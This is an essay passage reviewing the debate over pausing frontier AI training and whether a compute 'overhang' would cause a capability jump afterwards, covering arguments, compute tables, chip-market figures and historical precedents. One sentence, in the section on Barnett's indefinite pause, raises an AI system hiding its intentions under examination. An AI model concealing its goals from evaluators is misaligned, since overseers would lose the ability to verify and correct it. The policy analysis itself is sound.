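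Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who was also weakly against a pause, thought this implied that researchers had nothing left to do until somebody trained a stronger model, and he asked whether Belrose really believed that. He mentioned his own research, which drew on neuroscience and did not involve language models, and a project led by Paul Christiano on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, which he thought researchers could have done in 2017. Tom McGrath, who had studied the inner workings of the game-playing system AlphaZero, put much less value on such work. He would have preferred one year of current progress to ten years of research from before 2018.

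Zach Furman, another commenter, pointed out that even if McGrath was right about the past, people could not necessarily infer much about a pause from it. Early researchers did not know what kind of system would lead to AGI, but by 2023 most people in the field expected it to come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks, perhaps with some modifications. If they were right, what researchers learned from GPT-4 should carry over at least partly to its successors. This seems the best answer to Belrose's historical argument, because researchers would have GPT-4 and all smaller models to experiment on during a pause, whereas they had no suitable model before 2020.

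Chris Leong said the essay had made him more pessimistic about a pause, but he thought it absurd to suppose that researchers would return to pure theory when they had plenty of experiments to run on existing models. He blamed the slow progress of the earlier period largely on how few people had worked on the problem. The commenter Larks thought there was plenty to do for the next six months, after which researchers could test the results on somewhat better models. Greg Colbourn estimated that GPT-4 alone could supply material for hundreds of doctoral theses. The few alignment researchers Alexander consulted told him that they "still have their hands full with GPT-4", though he wanted a proper survey.

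Belrose then softened her claim, telling Leong that she did not literally expect a return to theory, only that research would become considerably worse once it was no longer in a loop with progress in capabilities. That is plausible for a long pause, because researchers would eventually run out of the most informative experiments on one generation of models. But it is a weak argument against a six-month pause, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 only in March and researchers had hardly begun to understand much smaller models.

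Jack Malde conceded that alignment research would suffer but questioned how much that mattered, since capabilities would stop advancing too and so would not outpace people's ability to control them. Meanwhile, governments could develop standards, regulations and other institutions, which might greatly reduce the risk. Malde thought this held even if only the United States paused, since it was in the lead. Belrose's argument about feedback does not apply to this benefit, because lawmakers can write rules without a stronger model to experiment on. They may need one to see what the rules should cover, and they may not use the time well. But governance was a large part of why the letter's signatories wanted the six months, and an estimate of a pause's value has to include it.

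### Extra time against time with powerful models

Stein-Perlman agreed that a jump would be bad but disagreed about how much to give up to avoid one. In a comment on Belrose's essay, he distinguished the total time until powerful AI arrives from the time people have with fairly powerful models before then. A pause can increase the total time while reducing the time with those models. He cared more than Belrose about total time and would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay. He thought they differed probably because he was more pessimistic about alignment and more confident that current research was useful. He also expected a smaller jump than she did.

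Like Christiano, he thought that years close to dangerous AI were worth more than earlier ones. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* he asked how much better two years of gradual progress is than two years of none followed by an instant leap to the same point. He gave no figure, but he thought it bad to rush through the capability levels just below those of very dangerous models. His notes in *Slowing AI* give reasons beyond Christiano's. In those later years, researchers would have a clearer idea of what the dangerous models will look like, governments would be paying attention, and laboratories might be able to afford the extra cost of building systems safely.

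Christiano's comparison of years lost and gained, from the argument over Altman's statement, can be turned round to fit a pause. Suppose that a pause adds some years now and that the jump afterwards removes some years that people would have spent with stronger models. The pause is worthwhile if

years paused × value of a paused year > years removed by the jump × value of each of those years

If laboratories pause for two years and then catch up by one, dangerous AI arrives one year later than it would have without the pause. People get two more years with GPT-4 but lose one year with stronger models, so they gain if a year with stronger models is worth less than two paused years. If laboratories catch up completely, people lose two years with stronger models, and dangerous AI arrives no later than it would have without the pause. The pause then does harm if a year with stronger models is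 worth more than a paused year.

Most of the disagreements are about the terms of this inequality. Belrose thought that a paused year was worth little because research would stagnate, and that the years removed were worth a lot. Byrnes and Leong argued that a paused year was worth more because of the work that remained, and Malde added governance as a further reason to value it. Stein-Perlman expected the jump to remove fewer years. Nobody in the exchange put numbers on these terms, so the conclusion that a pause would do more harm than good rested on judgement.

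The harm from the jump also depends on which years it removes. If laboratories catch up soon after the pause, they skip the models that would have come immediately after GPT-4, then return to their old path. Time with those models is especially valuable only if dangerous AI is close behind them. Otherwise the jump takes place among fairly weak systems, and people still get the later, more valuable period at its normal length. An overhang is therefore most dangerous when a pause ends near the threshold of dangerous AI, and Belrose did not argue that GPT-4 was near that threshold. She would presumably reply that every jump adds some risk, which is true but does not show that the risk from a small one in 2023 would outweigh the benefit of six months of extra work.

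At the start of the essay, Belrose placed the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, because societies do not pause most new technologies. She asked that the benefits clearly and significantly exceed the costs. Elmore replied that this was the crux of their disagreement. Florian Habermacher, another commenter, thought a pause justified if its expected benefits exceeded its expected costs by any amount, provided that people had counted every kind of cost. Barnett defended the stricter standard. He compared a pause to censoring a professor because an analysis found that doing so would bring slightly more benefit than harm. He argued that such calculations often leave out indirect effects, so a general presumption against bans should outweigh a narrow result. When nobody can measure the benefits or the costs, the choice of standard can decide the matter, independently of any argument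 about chips.

### Was overhang her real reason?

On the day the essay appeared, Stein-Perlman questioned whether the details of overhang were Belrose's real reason for opposing a pause. He found her reasons for scepticism plausible, but he was conflicted about pausing and saw no sign that she was too, or that she was looking for ways to buy time without the drawbacks. He named some policies that he thought would do this. Laboratories could stop publishing capabilities research and releasing model parameters, governments could regulate models according to tests for dangerous abilities, and the United States and its allies could slow down other countries. If she rejected these too, he would doubt that overhang was her "true rejection", the objection whose removal would change her mind.

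Belrose supported both regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities and the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for legal liability if an AI rapidly improved out of control. She was not opposed to American efforts to slow other states, depending on the details. But she was inclined to favour releasing model parameters and publishing research, partly because she thought that spreading capabilities widely would make a sudden takeoff by one AI less likely. She later called slowing AI in general a more reasonable position than a moratorium and said that her worry about overhang applied less acutely to it.

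The commenter titotal objected to Stein-Perlman's request, arguing that somebody who believes a pause would push the world towards catastrophe has no reason to sound torn about it or to suggest a better version. Byrnes added that Belrose was optimistic about alignment and so had less reason to want more time. When Stein-Perlman said it would be odd for Belrose to discuss overhang in such detail if it did not affect her conclusion, Byrnes suggested that she had given several independent reasons, each of which was enough by itself. In that case, no single one would be the real reason, because her conclusion would hold without it. Belrose confirmed that this was what she had meant and admitted that she could have made it clearer. After more misunderstandings, she added a note at the top of the essay saying that her opposition was "disjunctive".

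Stein-Perlman also doubted that Belrose's optimism about alignment supported her conclusion. She argued that if alignment is fairly easy, a pause has less to offer, so its side effects matter more. He replied that if alignment is fairly easy, a sudden jump in capabilities would do less damage too. His reply does not hold if the optimism depends on smooth progress, as Belrose's largely did, because she attributed almost all the risk of misalignment to fast takeoffs. Her position is consistent, but it depends heavily on the claim that a pause would make a fast takeoff more likely, which was the least supported part of her argument.

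In a note at the top of the essay, Belrose gave two reasons that do not involve overhang. She thought countries were unlikely ever to establish a global pause that worked, and she feared that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent global tyranny. In an exchange with Manheim on 21 September, she roughly estimated the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if efforts to establish a global pause succeeded, compared with a 1–2% existential risk from a failure of technical alignment. She therefore ranked tyranny as the most important effect of a global pause that governments actually enforced, followed by the added risk of fast takeoff and then the possible benefit to alignment research.

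Manheim complained that Belrose's condition was far too vague, since success could mean a world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspections. Belrose replied that she allowed for an ordinary treaty but thought a global pause would very probably need global governance. On her estimates, overhang is unlikely to be the deciding argument against a global pause. Even if a jump in capabilities doubled the risk from misalignment, it would add only one or two percentage points, a small fraction of the risk she saw from tyranny.

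Belrose did not rank the dangers of a pause by a few Western countries, the kind she considered realistic. Such a pause would not require a world government, so her largest worry would mostly disappear, and overhang would matter more relative to the other dangers. But countries outside the pause would keep training larger models, and the longer they did so, the more intermediate systems the world would see before the paused countries resumed.

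## How large a jump would follow a pause

Belrose's argument depends on laboratories making up most of the lost ground soon after a pause ends. Stein-Perlman treated that as an open question in *Cruxes for overhang*, which AI Impacts published on 14 September 2023, two days before Belrose's essay appeared. He thought a limit on training compute would lead to rapid progress later only if the limit ended suddenly or laboratories found a way round it, and if progress then returned largely to where it would have been without the limit.

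### Catching up or merely resuming

Stein-Perlman compared two simplified models. In the catch-up model, progress follows an underlying curve, and a laboratory that resumes training returns to where it would have been without a pause. In the delay model, progress restarts from where it stopped and continues at the old rate, so a two-year pause makes every later system two years late. He expected the truth to lie between the two models but did not know where.

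Suppose the imaginary laboratory's largest run is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its runs normally grow fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the largest models. It then pauses for two years. The table gives its largest run in FLOP, and the last column is for a laboratory that regains one of the two lost years.

| Time since the pause began | No pause | Catch-up model | Delay model | One year regained |
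|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before two years | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Just after two years | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Three years | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Four years | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.8 × 10²⁷ |

In the catch-up model, the laboratory's largest training run becomes 25 times larger in one step, so nobody can study the sizes in between. In the delay model there is no jump, and every intermediate model arrives two years later. A laboratory that regains one of the two years takes a fivefold step. At the same growth rate, a six-month pause leads to a jump of about 2.2 times in the catch-up model and none in the delay model.

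The choice of model also matters for a leading laboratory that pauses alone. If it can catch up, it regains its lead after resuming, but if it can only restart at its old rate, its lead shrinks by the length of the pause. Some critics of a pause warned both that cautious laboratories would give up their lead and that capabilities would leap afterwards. For a single laboratory, these warnings are in tension, because the more it can catch up, the less of its lead it loses.

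### What had kept training runs small

If the price of chips was the main limit on training runs in 2023, cheaper chips would allow larger runs as soon as a pause ended. Stein-Perlman doubted that price was the main limit. In a comment on Belrose's essay, he asked why nobody had yet spent a billion dollars on training a language model, and why spending had only recently passed $10 million. He guessed that returns diminish sharply once a run is more than a couple of orders of magnitude larger than established models. Another possibility was that engineers could not train one model efficiently on a very large cluster of chips, so the run would take years.

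He suggested two thought experiments to test this: how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been, and how much weaker a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be in 2023 than a few years later. He cited Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $40 million. At the same price per operation, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times larger, would cost $20 billion. If a lab with $20 billion to spend in 2023 would have wasted most of it, the obstacle was its methods, data or engineering, and cheaper chips would not have removed it.

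A laboratory also learns from each run how to carry out the next. Stein-Perlman thought a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he did not know how much better. A pause prevents these intermediate runs, so a laboratory that tried to leap 25-fold afterwards would be attempting something it had no experience with, and it might have to take smaller steps first.

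His last reason for expecting a smaller jump was that progress in AI feeds further progress. In *Cruxes for overhang*, he wrote that AI tools speed up research, better products bring in revenue and investment, a leading model helps a laboratory recruit and keep researchers, and the model's users generate data for training the next one. A frightening model could slow progress by provoking regulation, but he thought the net effect was faster progress. In the example, money and tools from the first year's model would partly account for the second year's run of 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. During a pause nobody trains that first model, so laboratories cannot simply return to the old curve afterward.

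The objection also does not apply to every way of slowing AI. Stein-Perlman noted that a policy could make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas, and neither would leave laboratories with a stock of unused compute. He thought overhang might not be a problem even for a limit on training compute, which he considered the most central case. But he did not estimate how much any of these obstacles would shrink the jump, and his example allowed for anything from no jump to a full return.

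### Better methods under a limit on size

A limit on large runs leaves researchers free to look for better algorithms, and they might look harder if they could not get more compute. Stein-Perlman thought this "sounds very false". He argued that staff who build larger training runs cannot easily switch to inventing algorithms, and that laboratories were not short of money for such work. He asked why a laboratory that could freely have made faster progress on algorithms was not already doing so. He added that some improvements become available or worthwhile only at a larger scale.

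A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that researchers look for ways to use more compute when they expect twice as much for the next run, but would look for something else if they expected no increase. Laboratories might therefore have an "efficiency overhang", large savings that nobody had tried hard to find because compute was growing so fast. A limit on compute could push researchers to find them. If some of the new methods also worked on larger models, laboratories would have more capable systems when the limit ended than if compute had kept growing.

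The commenter admitted that the efficiency gains easiest to find under a fixed limit would probably not work at larger scale, since researchers would no longer need them to. But the commenter thought existing models were very inefficient. Researchers had been slow to save computation by calculating with fewer digits, and they had largely ignored an alternative to the standard language model design that needed less computation to run. Stein-Perlman said that if searching for fundamentally more efficient techniques were a better way to find ones that scale, he would expect laboratories to be doing it already. The commenter answered that laboratories prefer small improvements that will probably work to large ones that probably will not. The commenter still accepted that compute limits would probably gain a moderate amount of time, because researchers could not change direction overnight.

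Later evidence supports the view that a compute cap would not stop work on algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists innovations with the compute used to develop them and counts how many would have been possible under various caps. It concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If past trends continue, the median innovation that needs a significant amount of compute will use about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much, so a cap at that level would still allow typical work of this kind in 2028.

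Better algorithms would make a pause less effective at holding back capabilities, but they would not make the jump at the end correspondingly larger. Laboratories could use them during the pause in any model below the limit, so capabilities would keep rising gradually. Only the gains that need a larger training run would have to wait until the pause ended, and researchers would not yet have tested those methods at full size. Algorithms would add much more to the jump if they worked better on large models than on small ones.

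### How long an overhang takes to use up

In *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023 but not published until 2024, the LessWrong user RobertM complained that people used the overhang objection to make several different claims. Some thought that a pause would do more harm than good, while others thought only that it would help less than a simple estimate suggests. Others objected to campaigning for a pause, because it would give the field a bad name or because people could spend the effort on something better. Evidence that laboratories would regain half the lost time would support the view that a pause helps less than expected, but would not by itself show that a pause does harm.

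RobertM focused on the claim that a pause would do net harm, which he thought relied on two beliefs. The first is that most progress in alignment will come from studying models close to superhuman ability. The second is that capabilities would rebound so quickly after a pause that alignment research would be less advanced, at any given level of capability, than if nobody had paused. He disputed only the second. He argued that the direct effect of a pause is to gain time, so an objector has to show that a side effect outweighs that gain. He thought people should presume that it doesn't until they had examined the details.

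He then compared two paths. In the smooth one, which an objector prefers, capabilities rise by one point a year for ten years. In the other, a pause stops progress for nine years and capabilities rise by ten points in the tenth. To prefer the smooth path, the objector has to assume that danger begins at ten points rather than at two or seven. If it begins at two, smooth progress reaches it in the second year, while the pause delays it until the tenth. The objector also has to assume that laboratories would gain all ten points at once, and that what researchers learn from safe models still applies to dangerous ones.

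RobertM's most useful contribution was to ask how long laboratories would take to "eat" an overhang, meaning to catch up after a pause. Suppose that without a pause people would have two years with models approaching superintelligence. If laboratories need eighteen months after a pause to install chips, prepare their software and train the intermediate models, people lose six months of that period, and if laboratories need two years, people lose nothing. He thought that anyone worried about overhang already expected this final period to last only a couple of years, so catching up would do much damage only if it took a year at most. He considered that unlikely, because some tasks must be done in sequence and extra money does not shorten them much.

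Epoch AI's later work on data centres also suggests that the jump would be limited. According to its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in compute considerably lengthens the wait between starting a project and releasing its product. Investors also prefer to grow in steps and see what each one earns. This limits a jump if laboratories start building only after the pause, but laboratories that expect the pause to end on a known date can build during it. RobertM's argument is therefore weaker when the pause is short and fixed than when it is long or uncertain.

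### The shortage of chips

RobertM argued against a sharp jump on the grounds that a pause would reduce demand for everything laboratories use, including chips, algorithms, software and trained people. Investment in each would fall, so all of them would be further behind when the pause ended. He thought the strongest evidence against a jump was the recent shortage of AI chips. In the comments, he explained that chipmakers had been too cautious to meet demand during a boom with no pause, and would probably be even more cautious if their largest customers suddenly wanted less.

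One commenter, Logan, thought that a shortage suggested the opposite. Logan imagined a three-year pause during which Nvidia released three generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. Better algorithms would contribute at least another factor of 64, for a combined factor of at least 4,096. If the largest developers also doubled their spending every year, the next training run would effectively be about 32,000 times larger.

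This estimate is far too high. The factor of four was one consumer card's speedup over its predecessor on existing models, whereas at Belrose's rate a fixed budget buys only about 2.3 times as much computation after three years. Logan's factors for hardware and spending alone multiply to 512, but without a pause, training compute growing fivefold a year would rise 125-fold over three years. Logan was in effect predicting that laboratories would end up above the old trend. Most of the gain from algorithms would also arrive during the pause. Belrose's rate and Logan's assumption about spending give a jump in compute of 2.3 × 8, or about 18 times. That is still large, but most of it comes from higher spending, and RobertM doubted that laboratories would keep raising their budgets smoothly while barred from training larger models.

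Logan replied that besides the largest training runs, people would still buy Nvidia's graphics cards for video games and want more computing power to run existing models. The chip shortage might come from physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories, or from Nvidia's near-monopoly, since a monopolist profits from producing less. In either case, a pause need not reduce production. Another commenter thought that existing commitments would sustain investment in hardware research for a few years, and that a pause would have to last at least five years to discourage many people from joining the field.

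A chip shortage can support both sides of the overhang argument. While customers want more chips than factories can make, chipmakers can lose some orders and still sell everything they produce, so the supply of computing power keeps growing during a pause. But the shortage also means that a laboratory that wants ten times as many chips on the day the pause ends will have to wait for them. It can make a large jump only if it already owns or rents the chips, probably to serve customers, and it would then have to divert them from that paying work.

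Another commenter thought the main crux was the kind of pause. The commenter accepted that RobertM's argument would work if governments stopped nearly all AI research, but considered that unrealistic. If they stopped only the largest training runs, algorithms and hardware would improve almost as fast as before, leaving "90% of the problem with overhang". The letter's signatories wanted the narrower pause, so this is a good objection to RobertM's claim that demand would fall for every input. It is less convincing as an estimate of the jump, because it counts improvements in algorithms that laboratories would already be using.

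### The search for a precedent

Stein-Perlman had doubted that history offered a good comparison. His colleague Jeffrey Heninger searched for one and published the results in December 2023 as AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* Heninger imagined a worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities that lasted five years and was then completely lifted. He defined the overhang as the difference between the capabilities that exist because of the pause and those that could exist if nobody had paused or the ban had fully ended. If the objection is right, a graph of capabilities should be flat for five years and then rise very steeply to its old trend.

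He looked for the same shape in several hundred graphs from two collections of data on technological progress, one with 135 entries and the other with 21 case studies. To count as an example, a technology had to stop improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a law, while an important input, such as engines for vehicles, kept improving. It then had to advance quickly because of the better input. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

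The closest example Heninger found was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and nobody improved the record much until 1963. During those years engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. When drivers put them in cars, the record rose rapidly, but only for two years, and it did not quite return to the trend of 1920–1940. He also noted that people spent little money on record-breaking cars. Somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier if the record had been more important.

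Progress in optical cables fits the expected pattern better, with a steady trend, a halt and a rapid return, but the halt came from the technology itself. Engineers had to make three changes at once to reach the next generation of cables, whereas most earlier generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast growth as physicists exhausted one design and invented another. Neither case shows what happens when a government stops something that engineers already know how to do.

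American Prohibition is closer to a pause in that respect. Between 1920 and 1933, general industrial methods improved and other countries continued to make alcohol, so American producers could have returned with much lower costs. Heninger found no comparable cost figures from before and after, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. He also pointed to nuclear power, whose construction costs in the United States fell in the 1960s and then rose as safety rules became stricter. Supporters of nuclear power who want lighter regulation hope to return to the costs of the 1960s, but they do not expect costs to drop to the much lower level that the old trend would have reached.

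Heninger knew of no good example of overhang. He thought it was plausible after an AI pause but should not be the default expectation, and that progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. One of his explanations was that a ban dispels the hype that a new technology depends on for money and talent. Investors might return quickly once the ban ended, but people who had moved to other fields would take longer to win back.

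A reader on the AI Impacts site replied that most technologies depend on research into the technology itself, which stops when people stop working on it. But AI may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper anyway. This is a reasonable doubt about the whole comparison. The land speed record supports it, because land speed was the only technology that came close to catching up, and its main input came from another industry.

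A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* proposed a different precedent, the treaty from the Washington Naval Conference, which restricted battleship construction until 1936. Aircraft kept improving in the meantime, and during the Second World War the United States built aircraft carriers extremely fast. The commenter counted an escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one and calculated that the American carrier fleet grew more than eightfold between the start of the war and 1945.

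Heninger looked into it and found data on total tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the American navy and perhaps the Italian, but not for the other great powers. A naval blogger known as Bean then convinced him that the data were unreliable, with some figures wrong by a factor of ten. Bean also objected that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the treaties or the war it would have had at most thirty by 1945. The case therefore cannot separate the effect of ending a restriction from the effect of a huge increase in spending. But if a military crisis ended an AI pause, the jump that followed would have the same two causes, and the commenter expected a pause to end this way.

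Governments have rarely stopped a strategically important technology while its inputs kept improving, so Heninger had few real tests of the overhang argument. His search is good evidence that technologies do not generally return quickly to their old trends after a pause. It is weaker evidence about AI, where such a return depends on whether chips would keep improving without AI development.

### Chips that depend on AI

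Heninger observed that record-breaking cars made up practically none of the market for jet engines, so engine development did not slow when drivers stopped setting records. AI, however, was already a major market for GPUs and the only one for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, so he expected regulation of AI to slow progress in chips. Other critics of the objection later made this their main argument. One LessWrong user asked people to stop appealing to compute overhang because AI progress had "wildly accelerated chip manufacture". Another participant pointed out that companies were building and restarting nuclear power plants to supply nearby data centres.

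The chip market has changed considerably since Logan mentioned video games. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it (93%) came from data centres. Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI absorbs resources as non-AI semiconductors face prolonged downturn*, reported that growth across the semiconductor industry was also coming increasingly from AI in large data centres. In a Fortune commentary, Rakesh Kumar (2025) urged chipmakers to look for uses outside AI and reduce the cost of advanced manufacturing so that they could survive a slowdown.

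These figures make it hard to believe that chips would progress at the same rate if AI companies stopped buying them. But the pause proposed in the letter would stop only the largest training runs, and Nvidia reports its data-centre sales by type of customer, not by whether the chips train models or run them. Albergotti wrote in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (April 2026) that leading laboratories feared they had bought too little compute, partly because demand had risen faster than they expected. During a pause, they could use chips intended for training to meet that demand, at least for a while.

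Chip production would also continue under existing contracts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters of 2026. The company expected to fulfil $203 billion of them in its next financial year. Nvidia might renegotiate some of these contracts, but suppliers would not dismantle their factories over a six-month pause in training. The objectors are probably right that hardware would improve almost as before during such a pause, but six months of better chips would add little to the jump that followed.

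If a pause lasted several years, chipmakers would have time to cancel factories and cut research, which would make the critics' argument much stronger. The best evidence against it is that supply has responded slowly even to rising demand. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* cites the analyst Ben Thompson's observation that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, had increased its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10%. If the boom barely raised TSMC's investment, a pause might not reduce it much either. Nvidia's growing commitments suggest that other parts of the supply chain respond more strongly, especially memory, which accounted for most of the latest increase in those commitments.

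Heads of AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, and an index of chipmakers' shares fell by 6% in five days, according to The Business Times' *Chipmaker stocks will weather any AI slowdown*. Its columnist still expected AI companies to need all their planned data centres and more. Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Rally As Investors Look Past AI Concerns* describes a recovery after Intel's chief executive said the company could meet only about half of its customers' demand for processors. Investors evidently saw some connection between the pace of AI and chip sales, but they soon gave more weight to the shortage. However, no pause had been imposed, and share prices reflect expected profits, so they are weak evidence of how quickly chips would improve during one.

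A formal model shows how much the growth of compute matters. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a laboratory that has built an AI able to automate software engineering and is working towards one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes eighteen months. The laboratory's compute quadruples every year whether or not it pauses, and the speed of its research rises with the square root of the compute it uses:

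research speed ∝ √(compute used for research)

After a one-year pause, the laboratory would have four times as much compute and could do research twice as fast as before. If it returned to its usual division of compute, it would finish the eighteen months of work in about eleven months and reach the final system roughly five months late. If compute only doubled during the pause and then resumed its normal growth, the work would take a little over fourteen months and the system would be about eight months late. If compute did not grow during the pause, the work would take the full eighteen months and the system would be a year late, as in Stein-Perlman's delay model. These durations follow from Gan's equations, but Gan did not publish them. They also depend on research speed growing with the square root of compute, a relationship Gan chose for the scenario and did not measure.

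Even if chips keep improving at full speed, the laboratory in this calculation regains only about seven of the twelve months, and that takes most of a year. Gan was interested in using the extra compute for safety research instead. A laboratory that starts a year late can keep to its original pace with an eighth of its compute, rather than the half it would otherwise have needed, and devote the rest to that research. It then has an overhang but makes no jump, provided somebody can stop it from using the spare chips to go faster.

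## How a pause would end

Belrose expected capabilities to rise rapidly "if the pause is lifted all at once", so her objection depends on how governments would end a pause. A laboratory with spare chips cannot make a sudden advance while the rules still stop it from using them. Her opponents said that nobody wanted to end a pause all at once, but their plans required governments either to keep the pause in place for a very long time or to loosen the rules carefully in stages.

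### The straw-man dispute

The day after Belrose's essay appeared, David Manheim complained in a comment of a "giant straw man". Belrose had assumed that some countries would impose a temporary pause. Manheim wanted early restrictions that would hold until stronger international regulation replaced them. National governments would immediately start monitoring large amounts of computing power, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and commit to building an international regime. He was annoyed because two other essays had set out this proposal in detail, and Belrose had been able to read them a week earlier.

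Manheim accepted part of her argument, agreeing that stopping temporarily and then removing all limits would make a fast takeoff more likely.

Belrose replied that although a stop-gap is temporary by definition, Manheim could not assume his pause would lead to a global agreement just because he called it a stop-gap. She thought he was very unlikely to get enough international backing. Without it, supporters of a pause would either go ahead with too few countries or give up on the pause. Her essay had also distinguished an ideal pause from the one that existing governments would most likely adopt if a campaign succeeded, and her objections were to the likely one.

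Belrose was predicting what governments would do with the campaigners' proposal, which answers much of the charge that she misrepresented it. But her prediction needed evidence about governments, and she mostly listed plausible pressures. Manheim pointed out that agreements fail in different ways. He said the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had mostly worked, and that the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, had been ineffective but had still changed a great deal. He could not think of many treaties or negotiations that had backfired. His examples don't quite test the overhang objection, which is about a treaty that works for years while unused computing power builds up, and then collapses.

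The Future of Life Institute's letter complicates Manheim's complaint, because its signatories had asked for a pause of at least six months without saying what would end it. Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that the debate's organisers had found nobody to defend that request. Manheim later said Matthew Barnett had persuaded him that a fixed-length pause was more plausible than he had thought. His complaint was therefore fair when applied to the people Belrose was debating, but a government might still have done roughly what the signatories asked.

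### A halt until AI is safe

Greg Colbourn thought that many objections to a pause wrongly assumed it would have a fixed end date. In a comment on Belrose's essay, he wrote that any serious pause would be indefinite, and that governments would lift it only after a global consensus that alignment had been solved well enough. He asked when any international treaty or moratorium had ever had a fixed expiry date. The Washington naval treaty had one, since it restricted battleships only until 1936.

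Colbourn expected chips and algorithms to keep improving during a pause. He wanted governments to make the few large chip manufacturers and data-centre suppliers build detection and remote shut-off into their products. Governments would then regularly lower the limit on training compute as algorithms improved. Once forbidden training runs were close to becoming too cheap to police, governments would also restrict hardware development.

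Rob Bensinger, whose view of the risk resembled Eliezer Yudkowsky's, also wanted a long halt. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, Bensinger (2023) argued that researchers had little idea how to make smarter-than-human systems reliable or safe, and that they needed far more time to build up the field and develop less opaque kinds of AI. He thought a voluntary, temporary moratorium was obviously a good idea but would not improve humanity's chances much by itself. He was not picky about the other details of a proposal if it really would stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Holly Elmore, who was leading protests against AI companies, wanted to require the companies to show that their products were safe. Alexander thought a total stop was the backdrop to her essay too.

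If governments waited for a solution to alignment, the overhang would matter much less, because people would know how to control a much stronger system. But researchers would have developed the solution on models below the limit, and the first large model after the halt would be the first real test of whether it still worked. Belrose's argument about feedback has some force here. The less opaque systems Bensinger hopes for would partly address this problem, since researchers who understand why a method works have better grounds for trusting it on a model they have not yet built.

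### Barnett's indefinite pause

In "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause", Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50% and thought it would be worse than a brief one. He defined it as legal restrictions with no predictable end date that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with no government intervention.

Barnett's evidence was that temporary bans sometimes become permanent. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, but the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963. In 2011 Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Barnett expected governments to extend an AI pause by default, because nobody knew how to prove that a new system was safe. A system might hide its intentions even under close examination.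 He doubted that companies required to prove safety could do so within decades, let alone six months.

Overhang was another reason he expected a pause to last. The longer a pause continues, the larger the jump in AI capabilities governments can expect when it ends, so they may keep extending it or relax it only very slowly. This conflicts with Belrose's forecast that governments would end a pause in a hurry. The two forecasts may apply to different pauses, since countries that had paused without their rivals would be under much more pressure to resume. But if fear of a jump makes governments cautious, a large overhang makes the sudden ending that Belrose feared less likely.

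Barnett worried about what it would take to sustain the pause. He estimated that 10²⁴ FLOP cost roughly a million dollars in 2023 and, based on one estimate of the human brain's computing power, thought this much computation might eventually be enough to train human-level AI. Even if an international ban made computer hardware 1,000% more expensive to produce, progress would cancel the increase within about a decade, since the price of computation was halving every two or three years.

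Better algorithms would shorten that time a good deal. Barnett cited an estimate that in computer vision the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every nine months. If language models improved at the same rate and chips improved at Belrose's rate, the two trends would cancel an elevenfold price increase in about two years. As more people became able to afford a forbidden training run, governments would have to watch more of them. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state. Alexander summarised the choice as one between a disastrous collapse that released the overhang and "increasingly draconian international pressure".

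The anonymous laboratory researcher in the debate replied that governments could ban AI research and hardware improvements as well, which seemed much easier than building a global police state. These bans would also stop the hardware overhang from growing, but they would go much further than the letter's signatories had wanted and would face the political obstacles that Belrose had pointed out.

Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship. He argued that the usual problem with global treaties is that countries do not sign them or that the treaties do not work, and he expected public support for a ban to disappear once it interfered with people's laptops. He also pointed out that California had nearly stopped house building without a police state. But if he is right that governments would give up before resorting to tyranny, the pause is more likely to collapse, which is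 the other risk in Barnett's dilemma.

According to Alexander, most participants agreed that any pause would be temporary, because methods and chips would eventually improve until somebody could train advanced AI on a laptop. When he severely limited everyone's computing power in an online forecasting model, the latest date he could get for the singularity was 2070, compared with 2040 by default.

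### Rivals and an early end

A pause can also end long before anyone can train dangerous AI on a laptop. Belrose argues that it would have to end by the time countries outside the pause caught up.

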